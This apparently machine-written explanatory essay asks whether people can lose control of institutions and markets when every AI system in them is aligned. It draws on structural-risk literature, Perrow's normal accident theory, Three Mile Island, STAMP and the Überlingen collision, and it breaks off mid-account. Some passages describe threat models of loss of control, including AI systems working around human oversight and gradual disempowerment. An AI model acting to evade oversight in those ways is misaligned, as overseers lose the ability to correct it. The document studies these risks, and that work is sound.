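# Can control over complex socio-technical systems be lost when no single AI system is misaligned?

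## What it means to lose control when every AI system is aligned

Since about 2018, researchers in AI safety and governance have argued, in various forms, that people can lose control of a system made of institutions, markets and automated tools even though every AI system in it does what its operator intended. The better-known worry is that one powerful AI system will pursue its own goals and escape the people in charge of it. If the researchers' claim is true, testing AI systems one at a time cannot be enough, however good the tests become. But individual systems deserve nearly all the attention they now get if the claim is false or true only of minor mishaps.

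In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each used a program to reprice their stock, and together the programs drove the price of one book above $23 million, where nobody could sell it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as a case of two parties working at cross purposes inside a larger marketplace. Neither program had to malfunction to produce this result. The sellers, their programs, the website and its rules formed a socio-technical system, meaning a set of people, organisations, rules and machines whose behaviour depends on one another. The parts of such a system that act, whether people, firms or programs, are its components. Some components are now AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps rather than only answering questions.

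### Control of the machine and control of the outcome

Most definitions of loss of control concern the AI system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it is narrow enough to pick out the events that call for a catastrophe plan. The Institute for Security and Technology uses a similar definition, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), in which the AI system strays so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to a safe state. This last definition rules out losing control when every system is aligned, because a system that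 never leaves its constraints cannot be out of control.

Yet writers who start from the narrow sense tend to allow for other kinds of loss of control too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems work around or against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust in the results. The passive kind can occur without any AI system disobeying people. *Signals in the Noise* likewise accepts that control may be lost gradually through drift and dependency, and quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date".

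Chin and colleagues define control in terms of what people want rather than what machines do. Control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and a goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever people do, or a fair lottery, which is won only by luck. They call whoever sets the goal the "entity" and whatever achieves it the "system", and the two can overlap. A delivery company is an entity that uses drivers and trucks as its system, but each driver is also an entity who has goals and uses a truck to achieve them.

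Let f(g, s) be "yes" when system s can reliably achieve goal g, and "no" otherwise. Someone is in control of goal g if they have a system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. Control is therefore specific to a goal. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls where the herd goes without controlling each sheep.

Every firm i may have an aligned AI system sᵢ that reliably achieves the firm's own goal gᵢ, so that f(gᵢ, sᵢ) = yes for every firm. It does not follow that anyone has a system that achieves a further goal G that all the firms share, such as a stable market or a dependable food supply.

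### What control requires

Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control must have. Each can be missing while every AI system behaves as its operator wishes.

People must be able both to choose goals and to abandon them. A parliament that cannot form a majority still exists, but it sets no goals. A tourist who refuses to leave a jammed road misses the flight and loses the holiday by sticking to a less important goal. An obedient AI system does not solve these problems, because it will keep carrying out its old instructions if the people who gave them can no longer agree on new ones.

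People who control a system also need a working control loop: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening, and then sensing again, including whatever the last intervention changed. Any stage can fail. Sensing fails when a bus company cuts routes using only data from its timetable app, because the data leave out elderly passengers who never installed it. The decision rule fails when a microphone is placed in front of its own loudspeaker. The amplifier works as designed, but it keeps amplifying its own output until the room fills with noise, because the rule doesn't account for how the surroundings will respond.

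Control also requires variety. The law of requisite variety, from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, holds that a regulator must have enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A boiler that can heat a house in an ordinary winter but not in a blizzard lacks variety. So does a thermostat that takes one reading a year, because it can't respond as often as the temperature changes. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety). A powerful boiler may have enough intrinsic variety to heat the house, but it lacks effective variety if its owner has capped it to save fuel.

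The number of requests alone can exhaust an institution's variety. An office that easily handles one information request may be overwhelmed by a thousand. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that many institutions have relied on friction: anyone could have filed hundreds of comments or applications, but it took too much time and money. Once AI makes filing quick and cheap, lawful users can overwhelm an institution even when each user's AI system drafts exactly what that user asked for.

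Last, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, and must fit each other wherever they meet. Chin and colleagues call this "goal alignment", which can be confusing because the term describes a relation between goals, not a property of an AI system. Their example is a firm in which one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output. If each manager had an aligned AI assistant, the firm would hire and dismiss staff even faster. The firm can't simply demand a perfect fit, because tighter rules for the parts usually reduce their effective variety. For example, a driver who must always follow the planned route can't take a detour when a road closes.

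This definition of control is obviously too broad, since it counts nearly everything as a loss of control, including the sinking of the Titanic and a missed flight. Chin and colleagues accept this and say that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time. If any such loss were enough, the claim that control can be lost when every AI system is aligned would be trivially true. To avoid this, they ask who lost control and at what level. If only four compartments had flooded, the Titanic's crew would have lost control of those compartments but kept the ship, which they lost because a fifth flooded.

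A government that can bring inflation down has more control over its economy than one that cannot, even if neither ever had full command of it. Some social theorists object that nobody ever controlled a society, which would mean there is no control to lose. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and that control is a fantasy. But the alternatives they recommend, such as watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, seem to be forms of control.

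### Aligned with what

"Aligned" has at least three meanings in this literature: aligned with the operator's intent, with a published specification, or with the interests of humanity. The claim that control can be lost when every AI system is aligned means something different under each definition.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the common definition of alignment, which is that an AI's goals, values and behaviours match what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, present systems have, so in practice researchers work on behaviour alone. Developers also publish specifications or "constitutions" that set limits on acceptable behaviour. A model can match its operator's intent and still violate its specification, for example by helping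 a dishonest business cheat its customers when the specification forbids fraud.

Under either of these meanings the claim is substantive: it could be true or false, and evidence bears on it. An operator's intent covers the operator's own business and seldom extends to what a thousand other operators are doing. A specification governs the conduct of a model, and a model can obey every line of it while the combined effect of many obedient models is something no line mentions. (A specification that required a model to protect society at large would shift the second meaning toward the third.)

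If an AI system counts as aligned only when its conduct serves humanity's interests, the claim that control can be lost while every system is aligned comes close to contradicting itself. People have an interest in being able to steer their own institutions. If the conduct of AI systems permanently takes that ability away, some of that conduct did not serve humanity's interests, so at least one system was not aligned. The claim could still hold if a system aimed at humanity's interests but failed for lack of information, or if each system's contribution were harmless alone and harmful only in combination with the others.

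Großmann explains why outcomes are a poor test of alignment. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, it had done good work. If Transformers later contributed to great harm, anyone judging by outcomes would have to call the system misaligned decades later. "Misaligned" would then apply to anything that ends badly, and no evidence could count against the label. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging an act on what people could have known beforehand, and Großmann wants alignment judged the same way.

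Intent is also ambiguous, since it may mean the instruction, the purpose behind it, or any result the person would have welcomed. The booksellers' programs followed their instructions but defeated the purpose, which was to sell a book. A workable definition therefore has to be fairly strict. An AI system is aligned when it does what its operator intends, within its developer's published rules, and both the intention and the rules are fixed before anyone knows the outcome.

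Using that definition, Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) likewise defines its terms so that good behaviour by the components need not produce good behaviour by the whole, which therefore needs its own assessment. The logic is hard to dispute, but the empirical support is weaker. As Großmann openly acknowledges, the cited experiments with groups of AI agents use differing notions of alignment, and none establishes that the agents were fully aligned before they interacted.

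The disagreement with mainstream AI safety may also be partly about what it means to solve the alignment problem. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved it. If a solution means that AI systems are faithful to their operators, the danger could remain even after the problem is solved. But if a solution has to secure humanity's interests, Großmann and the institute disagree much less than they seem to.

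### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

Harm that arises between systems is called structural risk. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from three other kinds of risk. In misuse, a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line that it did not know needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

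That last clause provides a test, which is whether the harm would go away if one actor changed. The test comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which introduced the structural perspective to AI policy. Its example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent reading, this helped to start and widen the First World War, though historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as their builders intended, and no one misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that it may be more useful to ask how an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off.

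Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, prefer the word "systemic" and state that such risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan, though they don't doubt them. They consider the category much bigger than the others and hard for a developer to address, because the remedies are often new norms and institutions. They also argue that alignment research helps indirectly, since a regulator can impose a rule on AI systems only if someone knows how to make the systems follow it.

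The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that the boundaries of structural risk are vague if "structural" just means that structural causes are especially important. In a comment on another post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah takes the word to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, in contrast to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for which people do blame Boeing. Most real disasters mix bad motives, incompetence and bad incentives, so classifying them by type is of little use. Structural risk also covers more than loss of control. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include monopoly and the erosion of privacy, and a society can suffer both while keeping the power to pass laws against them.

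The idea is older than modern AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow traced disasters in complex technologies to small failures that interact in unforeseen ways, and in 2018 Matthijs Maas applied that theory to AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the structural perspective in 2019. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay on "multipolar failure" imagined an economy of automated companies that nobody could switch off. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues surveyed the risks of many AI agents interacting, including miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The same year, Kulveit and colleagues proposed "gradual disempowerment", the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. By 2026 the idea was on official agendas. Casper and colleagues, for example, name gradual, systemic change as one way control could be lost.

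### Three grades of outcome and two questions

The wide definition of control covers losses as different as a missed flight and the end of self-government, so it needs a scale of severity. An accident is unintended harm that ends by itself or that people stop. In a runaway episode, a process reinforces itself faster than people can respond, but the system recovers. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from many firms wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, and people later reversed the damage, according to *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks. In a lasting loss of control, people can no longer set the system's goals or correct its course, and they cannot regain that ability.

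The scale ranks outcomes by whether people can recover from them, not by how much people suffer. People may recover from an accident that kills thousands, and Grey and Segerie treat even a catastrophic risk, which they define as one affecting roughly a tenth of the world's population, as something from which humanity could recover. A lasting loss of control might hurt nobody for years. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe permanent disempowerment as possible even if humanity survives and prospers. They don't count delegation alone as permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the machines, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control.

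The strong form of the claim requires a case in which every AI system was aligned and people could not stop or undo what happened. The booksellers' case meets the first condition, if "aligned" means that the programs followed their instructions. It does not meet the second, because either seller could easily undo the result by typing in a new price.

The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona is hard to put in a single category. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars. Chin and colleagues, who rely on the official investigation, note that the software also failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or to predict her path. The engineers disabled the brake deliberately,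 under pressure from the market and a new chief executive, but they did not intend the perception error.

Stopping a process does not undo its effects, so it may not restore control. Cutting the power to a data centre stops the software but does not bring back the staff who used to do the work, or what they knew. Saying that people "cannot regain" control is also a forecast, because nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, only judge that no means of recovery remains. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want separate evidence for each step, from the first failure through its spread to the loss of any means of recovery, because proof of one step does not prove the rest. Evidence for the later steps is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers whether many small losses of personal autonomy could add up across connected economic, political and social systems and cross a threshold.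 It calls the possibility "highly speculative" and notes that researchers have no empirical methods for detecting or measuring it.

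## Accidents from small failures that interact

In March 1979, several minor faults at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, combined to melt more than half of a reactor's core. Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and later developed normal accident theory. In his purest cases, an accident happens even though no designer, manager or operator does anything seriously wrong. "Normal" here means built into the system, though a normal accident may be very rare.

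### Component failures and system accidents

In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article that restates the theory, Perrow argues that equipment, procedures and operators all fail from time to time, because nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Engineers therefore add backups, buffers and alarms, which cope well with one failure at a time. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that designers didn't anticipate and operators weren't trained for. The combination gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators. Perrow calls the result a system accident.

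In a component failure accident, the damage follows a path that the designers understood. A dam that bursts may kill thousands, and nobody may be able to stop the water, but what happened is easy to explain. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's 1984 book, bases the distinction only on whether the designers had anticipated the interaction between the failures. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow regards them as preventable.

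Interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to system accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It arises when parts sit close together, share a supply, form feedback loops (chains of effects that return to their starting point), or give operators only indirect readings. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one stage can show up in another. Tight coupling means that a change in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. The steps have a fixed order, only one method works, and the only spares are those the designers planned for.

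Perrow's chart sorts familiar systems by these two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

A university is complex, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. Failures on a railway are usually easy to understand, even though the system is tightly coupled. Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled have failures that people cannot understand in the time available.

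The argument that such systems will eventually have an accident nobody foresaw rests partly on the number of ways their parts can combine. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. A thousand valves form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can test or rehearse them all.

Suppose that a plant has a probability p each year of meeting a harmful combination of failures that its operators cannot untangle in time. The chance of at least one such accident in n plant-years is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow expected American reactors to run for about 400 plant-years in the following five years. If p were one in a thousand, the chance of an accident in that time would be 33%. The chance approaches certainty as n grows, as long as p does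 not keep shrinking. Perrow concedes that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled later became simpler or looser, which can reduce p. An accident is therefore "inevitable" only if people do not redesign the system first, and even then it may not happen for a long time.

### What happened at Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water in a closed loop under high pressure. The steam generators transferred heat from this water to a second loop, whose steam drove the turbine. The pressurizer, a tank attached to the first loop, held a cushion of steam that kept the pressure steady.

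The trouble began in the second loop, where a faulty valve let water into equipment that purified the loop's supply, and the flow to the steam generators stopped. Engineers had noticed this fault before and thought they had dealt with it. A backup supply should have taken over, but someone had left two of its valves closed after a routine test. Staff expected to find the occasional valve out of position, since checking every one on every shift was unrealistic. Staff also had little time to find the mistake, because steam generators of this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some rival designs.

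With nothing to carry the heat away, pressure in the first loop rose and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened, as it should have. But according to the President's Commission, the valve failed to close when the pressure dropped, so cooling water kept escaping. An indicator in the control room showed that the valve was closed. The plant had added this indicator after an earlier failure of the same valve, but it registered only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Operators could normally check the drain pipe as well, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so a suspicious reading there was no longer strong evidence that the valve was stuck open.

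As the pressure fell, emergency pumps began forcing water into the first loop, and the operators cut them back to about half. By all accounts this was their most serious error. No gauge showed how much water was in the core, so they judged by the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Their training warned them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that could damage the plant, and they cut back the pumps to prevent this. But the core was losing its cooling water, and they did not know that water there was turning to steam, which made the pressurizer reading misleading.

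The instruments then made things worse. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. The computer's printer jammed and at one point ran an hour and a half behind. Operators read one temperature on a display as 230 degrees, while a late printout gave a much more alarming 285. When the pressure briefly jumped, they blamed a faulty instrument, which was a sensible guess because other instruments were faulty. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived in the control room realised what the others had missed, which probably saved the rest of the core.

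Perrow counts four failures, any one of which the staff could easily have handled by itself. The President's Commission put more of the blame on the operators, who in its view turned a minor incident into a major accident. Consultants for the nuclear regulator disagreed and traced the operators' errors to poor equipment design, training and procedures.

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that the accident was not a normal accident but a failure of management, particularly in passing on information. Perrow's own account contains good evidence for this view. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. This did no damage because the plant was running at only 9% of capacity. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both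 reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo went from department to department until a manager, asked about it at the water cooler, replied that there was no problem. An engineer at another utility had independently described almost the whole sequence of events in a 1977 report.

Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. The regulator received about 2,000 incident reports a year and had no good way to analyse them. Experts also disagreed about the right response, since some shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressurizer. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told plants to keep the emergency pumps running, but moved back toward the old instructions when this proved dangerous at another plant. This excuses the operators, who could not tell what kind of leak they had. It gives much weaker support to the claim that nobody could have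 foreseen the accident, because at least two engineers foresaw it in writing.

### When safety devices add to the danger

A backup helps only if it still works when the device it backs up fails. Suppose that two safety devices each fail once in every hundred emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 emergencies. But if a shared cause, such as a cut power cable, also disables both devices once in a thousand emergencies, both fail about eleven times as often. Engineers who overlook the cable will greatly underestimate this risk.

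A safety device can also start an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where designers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra precaution. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Three Mile Island, staff feared that a backup cooling system might leak, so a supervisor released radioactive gas to avoid using it. Trading halts in financial markets can likewise interact in ways their designers did not intend.

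Perrow concluded that some dangerous technologies need radical redesign and that society should abandon others. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic because, in their reading, the only safety measure Perrow considers is redundancy, or the use of backups. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or make the system easier to control, and these changes often reduce complexity. They also don't have to predict every accident. A ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink. Perrow also recommends simpler designs and looser coupling, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Whether firms will adopt such designs is a harder question, because complex and tightly coupled designs are often more efficient.

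Perrow also sees a dilemma about who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs central command, because events move too fast for discussion and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But a complex system needs local discretion, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs both, and Perrow doubts that any organisation can provide them at once. The changing instructions about the emergency pumps illustrate the difficulty, since a fixed rule is quick to apply but can be wrong for a different leak.

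### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts took the opposite view. They studied organisations that do hazardous work with few disasters, including two American aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system. They attributed the good records to leaders who put safety first, constant training and learning, backups, and a culture that lets people act on their own within a centralised organisation. If they are right, organisations can avoid Perrow's dilemma.

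Dulac and colleagues answer that these systems never combined interactive complexity with tight coupling, the combination Perrow considered dangerous. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it causes harm. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, which is the reverse of interactive complexity. The good safety records are also open to question, because carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. Roberts calls an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, but almost any organisation still operating would pass that test.

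If supporters defend Perrow by reclassifying every complex system with a good record as loosely coupled, no good record can ever count against his theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the related problem that an accident-free record never rules out a future normal accident.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since the organisations that look after them have strong reasons to avoid an accident. In *Limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan uses formerly classified archives to compare the two theories, and reports previously unknown near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. Extra safety devices often introduced hidden shared causes of failure, and tight coupling let one failure spread quickly to other systems. People also failed to learn from near-accidents because they were protecting their own unit's interests. Sagan judges that Perrow's theory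 fits this record better. An optimist can reply that none of these events led to an accidental nuclear war.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that Sagan replaces Perrow's theory instead of extending it when he brings in group interests and power. If rivalry between departments kept people from learning, better management might have helped, however complex the weapons were.

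### Measuring complexity and coupling

Hopkins also argues that the theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are too vague to identify which ones. Perrow largely accepts the first point. *Accidents, Normal* states that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. The charge of vagueness is more damaging because, without a way to measure complexity and coupling before an accident, anyone can decide afterwards that the system must have had plenty of both.

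*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes Frederick Wolf's attempt to measure the complexity of oil refineries. Wolf modelled a refinery as processing units joined by pipes, with points along the pipes where staff monitor and control the flow. He used the numbers of these parts to estimate how many states the refinery could be in, and used that estimate as an index of complexity. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

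This supports Perrow, but not conclusively. An index built from the number of units and pipes will tend to rise with the size of a refinery, and a bigger refinery has more places where a single part can leak. The accident counts also do not separate system accidents from component failures, although the theory concerns only system accidents. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that a refinery's resources were related to its reliability. Wolf treats resources as an aspect of coupling, since money and staff provide slack, but Hopkins could just as well call them a matter of management.

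Sammarco measured the complexity of computer systems using a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which. One measure is the number of independent paths through the diagram, which equals the number of arrows minus the number of variables plus two. A simple chain of four variables has three arrows and therefore one path. Adding four more arrows among the same variables raises the number of paths to five.

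Sammarco then asked 32 people to operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting system. They found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of the 15 measures taken from the diagrams were related to these judgements. The experiment shows that people can measure at least part of what Perrow meant by complexity before anything goes wrong. However, it recorded only people's impressions of a lighting system and did not record any accidents.

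### From a single plant to a society that uses AI

Perrow's theory is easiest to apply to one plant with one owner, but similar accidents can happen between organisations. In 1980 a Texaco oil rig on Lake Peigneur in Louisiana drilled into a salt mine beneath the lake, and the lake drained within hours, though nobody died. The encyclopedia article *Normal Accidents* explains that the people running the rig and the mine did not understand how their operations affected each other and did not communicate adequately. Afterwards each company blamed the other, and nobody examined the system as a whole.

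Yet failures often stay separate. Many computers had trouble with the year 2000, but the failures of cash machines, power plants and traffic lights did not combine into a disaster. Perrow took this as a sign that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems better than loosely connected networks of systems. Even serious accidents rarely become catastrophes. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in America over 20 years that could have been as bad but were not, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable.

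Researchers have still applied the theory to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) drew on Maas's 2018 paper about regulating for "normal AI accidents" and concluded that AI systems were already highly complex but not yet tightly coupled. Older translation programs, for example, worked in separate steps, and a check at each step could catch an error before it spread. Newer ones do the whole job in one network that is hard to inspect. But in 2023 few systems passed one AI model's output to another.

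Bianchi and colleagues added two properties to Perrow's, availability and incompleteness. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain an AI model, whereas few people can build a reactor, so failures can start anywhere in the world. Incompleteness means that AI models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do badly in unfamiliar conditions. This matters because the theory depends on small failures happening regularly, as they do with software that is right only most of the time.

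They expected coupling to tighten, and it has. AI agents now use tools and hand work to other agents, often without anyone approving each step. Großmann's point about friction suggests that institutions can also become more tightly coupled, since easy filing removes an office's slack even if nobody deliberately connects two systems. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a simple way to restore some slack. An AI system could, for example, ask the user to confirm before it operates a car's brakes or steering.

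Their evidence that normal accidents are coming is weaker. They report that an automated system in India denied food rations to a person who then starved, and that a translation program turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", which led to an innocent man's arrest. In both cases a single program produced a bad result and people relied on it, so these look like component failures. They also say Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow does not count it as a system accident. The 2018 Uber crash fits the theory poorly too, because engineers disabled the emergency brake under commercial pressure, and Perrow names such pressure as one reason preventable accidents keep happening.

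Still, the theory shows why alignment would not be enough to prevent such accidents. An AI agent running Three Mile Island with the operators' procedures and readings would have cut back the emergency pumps, and the core would have melted. The agent would count as aligned because it did what the plant's owners intended before anyone knew the outcome. People eventually brought the reactor under control, so even this imaginary case is an accident and not a lasting loss of control.

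It also depends on other failures. A valve stuck open, someone had left two others closed, and an indicator was misleading. Without those failures, the agent's decision would have done no harm. Perrow's theory therefore supports the claim that a system can fail badly when every AI system in it is aligned, because something else in it will always be slightly wrong. The theory does not show that a system can fail when every component behaves as designed. Dulac and colleagues, who note that Perrow concentrated on failures, argue that it can if working components interact in unsafe ways.

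## Harm when no component has failed

NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its engines shut down about 40 metres above the surface. The software had to stop the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground, but the legs also produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent. Neither the legs nor the software had failed. Engineers expected the false signals, and the software treated them as a landing, as its specification dictated. Nobody had included the false signals in the software's requirements.

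Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who worked on Dulac and colleagues' critique of Perrow, uses this case in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She calls it a component interaction accident, meaning that the harm came from how working parts affected one another.

### Why reliable parts can make an unsafe whole

In engineering, a part fails when it does not meet its requirements. Its reliability is the probability that it will meet them for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which Leveson defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. A driver who brakes too late can hit the car in front even though the brakes have not failed. Likewise, a chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours.

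Reliability and safety can conflict, so that improving one harms the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so it may do more damage when it does burst. People can also be unreliable but safe, as when operators ignore a procedure that would have caused an accident. The operators at Three Mile Island acted reliably but unsafely when they followed their training.

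Components are perfectly reliable if they all meet their requirements, but this guarantees that the whole system meets a safety constraint only if the constraint follows from those requirements. For the lander, the constraint was that the engines must run until touchdown. Its designers allowed the legs to send noise and required the software to stop the engines when it received such a signal, so the legs and software violated the constraint while meeting their requirements.

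Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* why testing parts separately does not solve the problem of harm without component failure. An aircraft's weight can be found by adding up the weights of its parts, because each part weighs the same on its own as it does in the aircraft. Safety usually can't be assessed this way, because it depends on feedback loops or on how the parts influence one another.

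The parts may also belong to different organisations. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ship's movement set off the devices. The ships and the devices had all worked, but customers could not drive the cars off at the other end, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

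### Accidents as a problem of control

Leveson proposes STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as an alternative to looking for broken parts. It treats safety as something that people and machines must maintain through control loops like those Chin and colleagues describe. In each loop, the controller, which may be a person or a program, chooses its actions based on a model of the process, which it updates using feedback. A thermostat's model contains little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller's contains the positions, heights and likely paths of many aircraft.

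Accidents often happen when the picture no longer matches the process. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died when it capsized. The captain believed that the doors were shut, could not see them from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show their position. (This was not a case in which every component worked, since the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep.)

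Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The brakes do not come on after landing |
| Given when it causes danger | The brakes come on during take-off |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brakes come on too long after touchdown |
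| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed enough |

The second type includes commands of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking too gently or only on one side. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, but an analyst can still miss cases within each type. An accident can also happen because nobody carries out a safe command.

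STAMP applies the same loop to managers, companies and regulators, each of which controls something below it. Problems are especially likely where two controllers share a process. *Engineering a Safer World* cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents that damaged equipment or material occurred where activities overlapped, although these areas were only a small part of the work.

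### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing cargo jet and a Tupolev airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. They had been flying at the same height on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that warns the crew about nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, issues instructions to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate these instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

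According to the official German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), 43 seconds before the collision the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS commanded a climb and the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued, although a copilot with no official duties on the flight twice pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, which seemed to confirm it.

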